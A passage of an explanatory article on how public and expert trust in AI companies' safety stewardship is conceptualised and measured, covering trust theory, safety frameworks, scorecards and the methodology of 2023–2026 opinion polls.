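# Measuring public and expert trust in AI companies' safety stewardship

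## Trust, trustworthiness and moral standing

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They also largely decide how to test those systems for danger, which results to publish and whether a worrying result should delay a release. Safety stewardship means a company's handling of the risks of the AI it builds, on behalf of people who have no say in it. Much of this is self-regulation, in which companies set and enforce their own safety rules, so the public and governments have to take a good deal on trust.

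Researchers have tried to measure both how much people trust AI companies and how much trust the companies deserve. Pollsters ask people what they think of the companies, while other groups publish scorecards that rate several companies on the same list of safety practices. A company can poll well and score badly without contradiction, because people's willingness to rely on a company is distinct from the company's conduct. Both are also distinct from its reputation for acting on principle.

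### What trust is

The standard definition of trust comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, a management research paper by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995). It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the trusting party, whether or not the trusting party can monitor or control it. The last condition matters most for AI companies, since hardly any outsiders can monitor them. Trusting an AI company therefore means being willing to rely on it without being able to check what it does.

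People can rely on someone without trusting them. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague only because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Similarly, a clerk's daily use of a chatbot is not evidence of trust if the office requires it. Predictability is not enough for trust either. When a boss always punishes people for bringing bad news, employees can predict his reaction, so they don't tell him bad news.

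What makes people willing to be vulnerable? Mayer and colleagues reduce a long list of candidates to three beliefs about the other party:

- **Ability** is skill within some particular domain. A company may be superb at training AI models and poor at protecting them from theft, so a person might sensibly trust it with one task and not the other.
- **Benevolence** is the wish to do the trusting person good, apart from any profit in it. The authors' example is a mentor's attachment to a protégé. The idea fits less easily on a firm with millions of users, almost none of whom it knows.
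- **Integrity** is adherence to a set of principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Both halves of this count. A firm that pursued profit at all costs, with perfect consistency, would lack integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejected that principle.

Each of these factors can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues add a factor that doesn't depend on the company, propensity to trust, which is a person's general readiness to trust others. It matters most before the person knows anything about the party in question. This is a problem for polls, because respondents who have barely heard of a company can still give an answer, and that answer may mostly reflect their propensity to trust.

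The model was designed for one individual trusting another inside an organisation, whereas "the public trusts AI companies" is a statement about millions of people and a whole industry. The paper that proposed the model warns that researchers confuse levels of analysis when they fail to specify who is trusting whom. Philosophers have also concentrated on trust between individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as the dominant paradigm and lists trust in groups and institutions separately. The three beliefs still help to sort out what respondents might mean by trust, though respondents may not mean anything so definite.

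### Whether the trust is deserved

Trustworthiness is whether a company deserves to be relied on, whatever people believe about it. A company that skips its safety tests is untrustworthy in that respect even if every poll respondent thinks highly of it. Mayer and colleagues call ability, benevolence and integrity factors of *perceived* trustworthiness, and perceptions of trustworthiness are classed here under trust.

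In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill describes trust as a response and trustworthiness as what people have to judge. She would have them look for competence, honesty and reliability. Her list omits benevolence, which makes a company easier to judge because nobody has to decide whether its executives care about strangers. She also thinks that more trust is a poor goal, since the clients of the fraudulent financier Bernard Madoff trusted him too much. People should instead aim to trust only the trustworthy, and to judge each matter separately. For example, people asked whether they trust primary school teachers might well ask what they would be trusting them to do.

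In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness*, O'Neill finds it puzzling that so much research on trust studies general attitudes without addressing whether those attitudes are well placed. She argues that such data serve people who want to influence the public and are of little or no use to anyone deciding whom to trust. She seems right about that decision, but she seems to undervalue polls a little. A government that wants to know whether voters would accept self-regulation by AI companies needs to measure their attitudes, although it cannot learn from them whether acceptance would be wise.

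In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, one of her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) points out that people who profess mistrust still drink tap water and call the police. Where they could easily do otherwise, she takes this as a sign that they trust more than they admit. But she makes an exception for public goods and public harms, which nobody can opt out of. Where people have no choice, their behaviour is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. Much of AI safety falls under this exception, because a criminal can use a chatbot to harm someone who has never opened one. The number of people who use a company's products is therefore weak evidence of trust in its safety stewardship, and researchers have to fall back on what people say, even though O'Neill thinks that is unreliable.

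### Moral standing and deference

People can trust a company for its engineering alone, but it has moral standing only when others recognize that it acts on principle and so take its word on safety seriously. Moral standing is close to what Mayer and colleagues call integrity, which is one person's belief about another, except that it depends on recognition by many people.

The nearest concept in the research literature is moral legitimacy. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016) reviews the field and defines legitimacy in general as the perceived appropriateness of an organisation to a social system, in terms of that system's rules, values, norms and definitions. The sociologist Mark Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguishes three forms. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from the audience's self-interest, as when customers approve of an assistant because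 it is cheap and useful. Cognitive legitimacy comes from familiarity, as when office workers can no longer imagine doing without the assistant. Moral legitimacy comes from approval of the conduct as right. Suchman explains that these moral judgements usually reflect beliefs about whether an activity promotes the welfare of society, as the audience's own values define welfare (quoted in Reinecke, van Bommel and Spicer, 2017, *When Orders of Worth Clash*).

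A favourable answer in a survey could express any of the three, or very little. Deephouse and colleagues distinguish organisations that are accepted because nobody has examined them lately from those that an audience has examined and found proper. An AI company with no bad press may belong to the first group.

The reference to the audience's own values adds a further complication, because different audiences have different values. Reinecke and colleagues argue that where several moral schemes compete, an organisation cannot earn legitimacy just by conforming to one of them, and has to work it out in argument with the people who judge it. Military work is one example. The summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, gives Anthropic the highest overall grade of nine companies.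 Its reviewers still criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", despite the company's limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A defence ministry might object to those limits instead, so any claim about a company's moral standing has to specify the audience.

Moral standing matters in practice because it can lead to deference, where people accept a company's judgement on safety in place of their own or a regulator's. *The emergence of private authority in the international system*, by the political scientists Hall and Biersteker, defines authority as legitimised power, meaning that the people subject to it recognise, without coercion, an obligation to comply. Bodies other than states can also have authority, which Hall and Biersteker divide into market, moral and illicit kinds. Others defer to a moral authority because they think it is principled.

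However, Hall and Biersteker find moral authority in non-governmental organisations and religious movements, and discuss firms under the heading of the market. Applying the term "moral authority" to an AI company stretches their scheme and calls for caution, because the company sells what it makes pronouncements about, which a human rights group does not usually do. Deference to a company also does not prove that it has moral standing, since Hall and Biersteker allow that consent can come from persuasion, trust or apathy. A ministry with no testers of its own may accept a company's results only because it has no others.

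### An invented company

Suppose a company named Merrowby sells a popular AI assistant. The assistant is polite, the advertisements are charming, and seven in ten poll respondents say they trust Merrowby to keep its AI safe. Two Merrowby engineers spend an afternoon checking whether an early version of the next model would help someone make a biological weapon. The company then releases a later version that nobody has checked, and by luck nothing happens. Merrowby is trusted but careless, and pollsters could not discover its carelessness by asking the public.

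Two years later, new managers have changed all this. Staff test the version that customers will get, outside specialists repeat the tests, and Merrowby has twice postponed a release. In the same year, a rival's system causes a disaster, and people think worse of every AI company. Only three in ten now trust Merrowby, although it has never been more careful. Their response is understandable, because they cannot tell Merrowby from its rival.

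Merrowby then turns down a very large contract because the work would breach its published principles. Legislators and some old critics praise the decision. But when Merrowby announces that its next model is safe, the regulator still orders its own tests. When Merrowby writes to competitors urging them to slow down, they admire the letter but do not slow down. Merrowby has moral standing but gets almost no deference. Again, this need not be a mistake on anyone's part. Principled people can run bad tests, so believing in Merrowby's integrity does not settle whether it is competent. And a legislator may hold that no company, however principled, should decide for everybody how much risk is acceptable.

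### Safety frameworks and system cards

Outsiders struggle to tell a careful company from a careless one because most of what they know comes from two kinds of document that the companies write themselves.

A safety framework is a document in which a company states which risks it tests for and what it will do when a threshold is reached. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A typical framework names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and describes the level at which that capability would be unacceptable without further protection. It commits the company to certain safeguards, or to a delay, if a model reaches that level.

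A system card, or model report, accompanies a model at its release. It is the company's own account of the tests it ran on that model, the results and the safeguards it added, whereas the framework contains the company's promises.

An outsider would have difficulty verifying that account. The company usually chose the tests, ran many of them on its own machines and wrote up the results. To repeat a test exactly, an outsider would need access to the model as it was when the company tested it, perhaps with the safeguards off. They would also need test materials that the company may have good reason to keep secret. For example, publishing a detailed test of weapons-making knowledge is itself dangerous. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, and this catches some false claims, but it doesn't cover systems that run only inside the company or show how someone there decided that a result was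 good enough.

The seven expert reviewers for the 2026 index also had too little information. The Future of Life Institute had to send the companies a questionnaire on subjects they publish too little about, such as whistleblower protection and external testing. Even then, it remained unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. At OpenAI, the leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group. Staff might supply some of the missing information, but the index faults Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

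Companies can also change their promises. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Genuinely independent audits, which the index finds missing from some frameworks, would help but would not remove the need for trust. O'Neill asks whether auditors, examiners and police are themselves trustworthy, and concludes that people need trust because every guarantee is incomplete.

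### The instruments

Two of the instruments are surveys. General polls sample the public, and expert surveys cover AI researchers, policy specialists or company staff.

The others are scorecards. Besides the AI Safety Index, they include the ratings of SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses how companies manage risk. AI Lab Watch is the website of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman. When he announced a rebuilt version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) admitted that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information, though he told a sceptical reader that the numbers were much better than nothing. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, covers how much companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models on which developers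 build many products.

| Instrument | Who runs it | Whom or what it observes | Scale | First and latest edition | Concept observed directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General polls | Polling firms, research institutes, universities | Samples of the public | Shares choosing each answer; net favourability (positive minus negative views) | Many separate series | Trust, as people report it |
| Expert surveys | Universities, research institutes | AI researchers, policy specialists, company staff | Shares choosing each answer; average ratings | Separate surveys, few of them repeated | Trust, as better-informed people report it |
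| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Nine companies on 37 indicators (single practices or facts) | A to F, averaged over seven reviewers | Late 2024; July 2026 | Trustworthiness, in part |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI | Companies' risk management, as their documents describe it | Percentage | 2024; revised 2025 | Trustworthiness, in part |
| AI Lab Watch | Stein-Perlman | Companies' safety practices, from public information | Percentage | 2024; rebuilt May 2025 | Trustworthiness, in part |
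| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Researchers led from Stanford University | Companies' disclosures about their models | Points out of 100 | 2023; revised 2024 and 2025 | Disclosure, which is evidence for judging trustworthiness |

Scorecards are substantially limited because they can cover only conduct that leaves some public trace or that a company agrees to describe. The Future of Life Institute itself warns that stated commitments are an unreliable proxy for safety practice at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Transparency is an even weaker sign of good conduct, since a company could openly disclose that it tests very little.

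Moral standing does not appear in the last column. Pollsters could ask whether people believe a company acts on principle, which would at least separate that belief from liking its products. But to observe the effects of moral standing, a researcher would have to look for acts of deference, such as a regulator dropping a test because a company vouched for the result, and then find out whether the regulator did so out of respect for the company or because it was short of staff.

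## Asking the public whether it trusts AI companies

Most Americans tell pollsters that they don't trust the people who run AI companies, but the size of the majority depends a good deal on the question. In July 2023 the polling firm YouGov surveyed voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours a cautious approach to AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported that 82% said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Two months later the non-partisan Pew Research Center found that 33% of adults had confidence in technology leaders, which leaves about 67% with little or none.

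The pollsters asked about different people doing different things and offered different answer choices, so these figures can't safely be read as a slow recovery of trust, even though they look like one in order. The table sets the three polls beside a May 2026 survey by the firm co/efficient, taken from Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a consultancy's press release. Words in quotation marks are exact, and the other questions are paraphrases.

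| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, in Axios | 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | Whether respondents trust tech executives to regulate AI | 82% do not |
| co/efficient, in Veleonis | 2–4 May 2026 | 1,566 registered US voters | Which of eight companies respondents trust most to develop AI responsibly | 59% choose none or are unsure |
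| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | How much trust respondents have in the leaders of AI companies | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none at all 45% |
| Pew Research Center | 16–23 November 2026 | 1,754 US adults | "How much confidence, if any, do you have in" technology company leaders "to act in the best interests of the public?" | A great deal 4%, a fair amount 29%, not too much 45%, none at all 22% |

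### Whom the question names

"Technology company leaders" includes the head of Apple, and respondents may think it also includes the owner of a payroll software company. "Leaders of AI companies" is narrower and probably brings to mind a few people who are often in the news.

The way a survey question names a group seems to affect how much confidence people report in it. Pew Research Center's *Trust in Science Survey* (2026) lists past answers to the same confidence question for other groups. In late 2018, 56% of adults reported at least a fair amount of confidence in "journalists" and 48% in "the news media", although the news media consist largely of journalists. In the same survey, 80% reported that much confidence in school principals, and 77% did when the question also named superintendents.

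The label "AI" may itself make Britons view companies less favourably. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that 59% of Britons had an unfavourable view of AI companies and 50% of Big Tech, even though Google, Microsoft and Meta belong to both groups. The American gap between Quinnipiac's 74% and Pew's 67% is in the same direction and about as large. The resemblance is only suggestive, because YouGov measured dislike in Britain while the American pollsters measured trust. Still, the choice between "AI companies" and "technology companies" could explain the whole American gap.

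### What respondents are trusting them to do

Answers also depend on which task the question mentions. Around the start of April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens how much they trusted AI with each of four tasks. While 47% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, only 23% trusted it that much to make ethical decisions. The same people used the same scale, so the 24-point gap must come from the task. The question was about AI systems, but there is no obvious reason why answers about companies would vary less by task.

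A voter can think well of technology executives and still not want them to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute's 82% figure is therefore best read as a rejection of self-regulation, and it shows less about how people regard the executives. Pew's question about acting in the public's best interests comes closer to measuring what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence.

Quinnipiac's question doesn't specify a task, so respondents have to supply one. The same is true of a question YouGov put to Americans in November 2026, "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026). O'Neill's objection applies directly to the phrase "in general", which leaves open what the leaders are supposed to be trustworthy at. One person may be thinking of chatbots that give children bad advice, and another of the electricity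 that data centres use.

Co/efficient's phrase "develop AI responsibly" comes closest of the four to safety stewardship. But when asked how AI could help or harm them, 34% of voters mentioned job loss and 32% misinformation, so some may have understood a responsible company to be one that doesn't put people out of work. No question in the table asks whether a company tests its models properly or would delay a release that looked dangerous. A pollster could ask that, but few respondents would have any basis for an answer.

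News reports about "trust in AI" often concern something other than trust in AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured trust in a product. It found that in March 2026, 21% of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK* reports a survey by the consultancy EY in which 43% of Britons trusted companies that use AI-powered services, a category that includes many banks and supermarkets.

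### The answers on offer

Quinnipiac and Pew both gave respondents four degrees to choose from, and their totals for distrust are only seven points apart, but the shares choosing the lowest answer are 23 points apart. In September, 45% told Quinnipiac that they had no trust at all, while in November, 22% told Pew that they had no confidence at all. A newspaper that reported only the lowest answer could truthfully put the share of Americans with no trust in these leaders at nearly half or about a fifth, depending on which poll it used.

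Several things could explain the difference between the polls. Quinnipiac's interviewers read the answer options aloud by phone, and listeners may remember the last one best, whereas most of Pew's respondents read the options on a screen. "Trust" may also be a more demanding word than "confidence". And Quinnipiac's release opens by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have been less fresh in people's minds by mid-November. The published figures don't show which explanations are right, so the combined share with little or no trust deserves more weight than the share with none.

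The share of people recorded as having no opinion also depends heavily on whether the pollster offers "not sure" as an answer. In YouGov's April survey, 30% chose it when asked whether the federal government should stop states from regulating AI, and 11% chose it when asked whether AI needs more regulation. Pew's question about technology leaders has no such option, and fewer than 1% gave no answer, but some of those who answered may have had no opinion. When Pew asked in October 2025 how much various institutions contribute to American science, it offered "not sure", and between 8% and 13% chose it, depending on the institution. In the same survey, no more than 1% skipped any of the confidence questions.

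When asked, many respondents admit that they know little about AI. In March 2026, 34% told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they knew "just some" about AI and 19% that they knew hardly anything. Yet in September, 98% of Quinnipiac's respondents rated their trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many of those ratings must reflect little more than the respondent's propensity to trust.

Pollsters who offer a "not sure" option must decide whether to count those answers in their percentages. Suppose that of 100 people, 20 trust AI companies, 50 do not and 30 are not sure. The share who distrust the companies is 50% of everyone but 71% of those with an opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, states that it includes unsure respondents in its percentages. A survey of Americans aged 18 to 34 by the polling company Generation Lab for the broadcaster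 CNBC seems to have had no "not sure" category. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names* reports that 35% trusted Satya Nadella of Microsoft to act responsibly on AI and 65% did not. These figures add up to 100%, although some respondents probably had no opinion of him.

Co/efficient's 59% has the opposite fault: it combines people who distrust all eight companies with people who have no idea. A headline writer could present the figure as distrust or as ignorance, and readers couldn't tell from the combined number which was right.

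### The margin of error

Even a perfectly worded question, put to a random sample, gives a result that differs by chance from what the whole population would have answered. The margin of error is the range within which that difference will probably fall. By convention pollsters set it so that it would cover the population's figure in 95 samples out of 100. The formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √( d × p × (1 − p) ÷ n )

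Here p is the share of respondents who gave the answer, n is the number of respondents, and d is the design effect. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate gives 95% coverage. Pollsters usually quote the margin for p = 0.5, where it is widest.

The design effect is the ratio of a poll's sampling variance to that of a simple random sample of the same size, so a value of 1 means no loss of precision. It arises mainly from weighting. If too few young men respond, the pollster counts each one more heavily. The estimate then depends more on a few people, which increases its random error.

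Quinnipiac's March 2026 AI poll reached 1,397 adults by telephone, and The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* gives its margin of error as 3.3 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,397), or 2.6 points. In a method note for a May 2026 survey of 1,316 adults, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) states that its margins include the design effect. If the March margin did too, the design effect was (3.3 ÷ 2.62)², or about 1.6, and the poll was about as precise as a simple random sample of 880 adults.

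If the September poll had the same size and design, the margin of error around its 74% would be 1.96 × √(1.6 × 0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 1,397), or 2.9 points, giving a range of roughly 71% to 77%. Pew's margin on technology leaders was 2.6 points, according to *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026), an article on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. The margin for the difference between two separate samples is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, which here is 3.9 points. The gap between Quinnipiac and Pew is seven points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, and differences in wording, method or timing probably contributed.

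Annenberg publishes its design effect, so readers don't have to infer it from the margin of error. For its survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, the design effect was 1.67. With that value, the formula gives a margin of 3.49 points, compared with the published 3.48. The effect can be much larger. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a survey of 6,871 adults in June 2025 with a margin of 2.1 points, about what a simple random sample of 2,200 would give. Pew had interviewed extra Black and Asian Americans to learn more about those groups, then had to weight them down in the national figures.

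Some pollsters leave the design effect out of their margins of error. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, reports a margin of 2.2 points, which is what the formula gives when d is 1. But the pollsters weighted the sample, so d was almost certainly higher. With a design effect like Quinnipiac's or Annenberg's, the margin would be about 2.8 points. Co/efficient's margin of 2.5 points for 1,566 voters also matches the formula with no design effect. These omissions matter less than question wording, since the eight-point difference between "journalists" and "the news media" is well outside any of these margins.

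### Leading questions and agreement

A leading question gives respondents a reason to prefer one answer. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for an American advocacy group, contains a clear example. The pollsters asked whether people believed that AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, and gave as examples developing biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons and blackmailing users. Some 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. It is easy to agree that something "could" happen, and the examples suggest dangers that respondents might not have thought of themselves. In the published results, the next question is whether AI companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had just been asked about nuclear weapons.

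How many points the examples added is unknown, because the pollsters did not ask a random half of the sample the same question without them. Quinnipiac's September question on safety standards mentioned a drawback instead. It asked whether people would support requiring AI companies to meet independent standards even if this slowed development, and 86% said yes. So support for safety rules does not depend on frightening people first, though doing so may change the level of support.

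Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. This agreement bias would be a serious problem for a statement such as "AI companies can be trusted to develop AI safely". In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. The two shares total more than 100%, so if the same people answered both items, at least 21% agreed with both.

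Agreement bias would produce that pattern, but so would sensible answers, since a technology can easily have both kinds of outcome. A better test would give half the sample the statement that AI companies can be trusted and the other half the statement that they cannot. If 40% agreed with the first and 75% with the second, at least some people would be agreeing out of habit. Pew avoids the problem by asking how much confidence people have, "if any", so there is no statement to agree with.

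### Who pays for the poll

The AI Policy Institute, Demand Progress and the Future of Life Institute, which also publishes the AI Safety Index, all want tighter rules on AI. Veleonis advises executives on public opinion, and a finding that AI companies are unpopular is good for that business. A sponsor can affect a poll by choosing the questions and how they are worded, or by publishing only the results it likes. By contrast, Quinnipiac University pays for its own polls, according to the method notes of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), although it may still benefit from the publicity.

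The 82% should not be discounted simply because an advocacy group commissioned the poll. The same AI Policy Institute poll found 56% of voters in favour of a federal agency to regulate AI, far below the 86% who told Quinnipiac that they wanted independent safety standards. If the Institute were inflating its results, it might be expected to report a higher figure. The two questions differ, so the comparison does not rule out bias, but it does show that a sponsor's name is a poor guide to the size or even the direction of a bias. The wording is a better guide, and a poll whose sponsor does not publish it deserves less weight.

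### Who answers

Pew recruits its panel by mail, using a random sample of addresses from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. In each household it invites the adult with the next birthday, and people cannot volunteer. YouGov's regular panel consists of people who signed up. The firm selects a sample of them and weights it to resemble the population. Such opt-in panels are cheaper and faster, but the margin of error assumes random selection, so for an opt-in sample it holds only if the weighting has removed every relevant difference between people who join panels and everyone else.

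Polls about AI are especially prone to self-selection bias, because people who join online panels may be more at ease with technology. In another YouGov project, over 1,200 British adults told an AI interviewer what they would like to say to the heads of AI companies. People who object to AI on principle are unlikely to agree to such an interview, and YouGov itself warns that the participants were not nationally representative because they had chosen to take part.

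The evidence on ordinary opt-in surveys is more reassuring. In YouGov's April survey, about 48% of Americans said they used AI tools at least several times a month. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 67% of a panel recruited by random sampling, surveyed in February and March, had used AI at least a few times in the past month. If anything, YouGov's volunteers used AI less, though the two questions may have prompted people to count different things as AI. On regulation, 75% of YouGov's respondents wanted more, and 65% of Annenberg's thought the government had done too little. The Decoder reports 74% for a similar question in Quinnipiac's poll of randomly chosen telephone numbers. The two random samples therefore differ by nine points, while YouGov's result is within one point of Quinnipiac's.

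Random selection doesn't fully remove bias, because many of the people selected don't answer. In Pew's survey of June 2025, 58% of the panel members invited took part, but the cumulative response rate was 2%, counting everyone who ignored the original letter or later left the panel. Pew's panel therefore also depends on weighting to correct for the people who don't answer. Its advantage is that nobody can join by seeking out surveys.

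### Compared with what?

A result such as 33% is hard to interpret without a comparison. In Pew's November survey, three-quarters of Americans expressed a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the military. The figure was 71% for the police, 56% for religious leaders, 52% for journalists, 38% for business leaders and 32% for elected officials.

Confidence in elected officials was one point lower than confidence in technology leaders, a difference far too small to rank the two groups, although Pew's summary puts technology leaders last. The comparison with business leaders is more useful. About 62% of Americans lack confidence in business leaders in general, and about five points more lack confidence in technology leaders. Pew asked about the two groups on separate versions of the survey, each given to half the sample, so the margin of error for the difference is about 3.7 points. The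 gap is probably real, but it is small. Pew's question therefore seems to measure mostly a low opinion of people who run large companies, which has little to do with how any of them handles AI.

The benchmark also changes over time, so it should come from the same survey as the figure being compared with it. Confidence in business leaders was 48% in April 2020 and 35% in the autumn of 2023. The 33% figure for technology leaders is 15 points below the first of these but only 2 points below the second.

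In YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, 59% of Britons had an unfavourable view of AI companies, compared with 64% for social media companies, 54% for energy companies and 52% for arms manufacturers. AI companies were among the less popular industries, but tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular.

More Britons dislike AI companies than dislike arms manufacturers, but this is unlikely to mean that they have compared the two industries' safety procedures. Favourability reflects anything a respondent associates with an industry, which for energy companies probably includes heating bills. An earlier British question, in YouGov's *How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies* (2025), at least specified "technology companies that create artificial intelligence (AI) models", which excludes firms that only use AI. But it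 still asked about favourability, and a person may dislike a company whose safety tests are excellent.

Government is the more important comparison because its rules are the main alternative to self-regulation. In 2023, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. In co/efficient's 2026 survey, 83% distrusted Congress to regulate it responsibly. The polls are almost three years apart, but they cover nearly the same task, and lawmakers do no better than executives. EY's British figures are similarly close, with 43% trusting companies that use AI-powered services and 41% trusting government agencies to manage AI-related data.

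Even so, 58% of co/efficient's respondents favoured more federal regulation. People can reasonably want rules from a body they distrust. They may think that Congress would regulate AI badly but that companies left to themselves would do worse, or they may hope that Congress would hand the work to specialists. In the Generation Lab survey, 40% of young adults wanted the federal government to set the rules for AI, 36% preferred an independent expert body, and only 8% wanted no regulation. A legislator who cites public distrust of AI companies as a reason for new powers should therefore find out whether the public would trust whoever received those powers.

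Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the tech industry for reasons that go back decades, and that AI is only the latest case (quoted in Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers*, 2026). The comparisons with business leaders and elected officials mostly support his explanation. But Americans' distrust is selective, since they have confidence in the military and the police. The explanation is also convenient for the head of an AI company because it attributes most of the distrust to events before his company existed.

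### Other countries

Nearly all of these results come from the United States and Britain, and trust in the alternatives to self-regulation varies widely between countries. In a 17-country study by the accounting firm KPMG, published in February 2023 and reported by Axios, 71% of people thought that AI regulation was necessary. The share who were confident in the government's ability to regulate AI was 86% in China, 70% in India and 60% in Singapore, compared with 49% in the United States, 47% in Japan and 45% in Britain.

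These figures are old for a fast-moving subject, and they concern governments, so they cannot be used to rank countries by trust in AI companies. They do affect how to read the American polls. KPMG's 49% for "government" is far above the share who trusted Congress in co/efficient's survey three years later, which was at most 17%. Some of that gap may reflect a real fall in trust, but "government" also covers agencies and officials, whom people may trust more than their legislators.

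The 41-point gap between China and Britain is too large to be explained by sampling error, but it is unclear how much of it reflects a difference in trust. "Confidence" may have no exact equivalent in some languages, and people in some countries choose high ratings more readily than people in others, whatever the question. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise their government to an interviewer. Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing answers within each country first, for example by asking the same people about AI companies, their government and other industries. They can then compare the gaps between those answers across countries, instead of the levels.

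## Asking the public about named companies and their leaders

A poll about "AI companies" can't show whether people consider Anthropic more ethical than Meta, so some pollsters ask about companies by name. In co/efficient's May 2026 survey of voters, Google came first among eight companies on developing AI responsibly, with only 10%. Another 59% chose none of the companies or were unsure. The other seven companies shared the remaining 31%, an average of about four points each, which makes them hard to rank.

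The pollsters also measured net favourability, or positive views minus negative ones. Veleonis, the consultancy that published the survey, reports that net favourability among voters averaged +20 points for Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and ranged from −20 to −42 for Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI. The press release doesn't give a separate figure for each company or explain how the pollsters counted people who had never heard of a company. A large part of the public hasn't heard of some of the eight.

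### Who has heard of the companies

*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) asked 2,187 registered voters in March 2026 which companies on a list they had heard of. Of these voters, 96% had heard of Google, 74% of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI. The list included a fictitious company, Moros, which only 1.8% claimed to have heard of, so few people were bluffing.

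Among voters, awareness of Anthropic was 20 points higher for Democrats than for Republicans, 26 points higher for people with a postgraduate degree than for those with no more than a high school education, and about 12 points higher for men than for women. A pollster who questions only voters who have heard of Anthropic is therefore surveying a group that is more educated, more Democratic and more male than the electorate.

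Recognition also depends on how the question names the company. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults, 51% had heard of "Grok (xAI / Elon Musk)", more than three times the share of voters who recognised xAI by itself. "ChatGPT (OpenAI)" reached 90% but "Claude (Anthropic)" only 51%, so naming its product seems to help Anthropic much less.

### How the scoring can reverse a ranking

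Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people about two invented companies, Dunmoor and Pellick. Nine in ten have heard of Dunmoor and three in ten of Pellick.

| | Dunmoor | Pellick |
|---|---|---|
| Have heard of it | 900 | 300 |
| Positive view | 360 | 90 |
| Negative view | 450 | 180 |
| Have heard of it, no view either way | 90 | 30 |
| Net score over all respondents | −9 | −9 |
| Net score over those who have heard of it | −10 | −30 |

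The companies tie when the pollster scores them over everyone, but Pellick is 20 points behind among people who know both names well enough to recognise them. The two scores are related by a simple formula:

net score over everyone = share who have heard of the company × net score among those people

Dunmoor's score is 0.9 × −10 and Pellick's is 0.3 × −30, so both come to −9. Being less well known moves a company's score towards zero, which raises the score if the people who know the company dislike it and lowers the score if they like it.

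Now suppose ten of Pellick's critics switch to a positive view. Its score among all respondents rises to −7, two points ahead of Dunmoor's, but its score among those who have heard of it is still about −23, which is 13 points behind Dunmoor's. A newspaper could truthfully report that either company was the less unpopular, depending on which score it used.

The same thing happens with real public figures. In April 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 2,000 adults for their opinions of several technology executives, with the option to say they were not familiar with the person. It published the results separately in *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026), *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is* (2026) and *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026). The last two columns below are calculated from its unrounded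 percentages.

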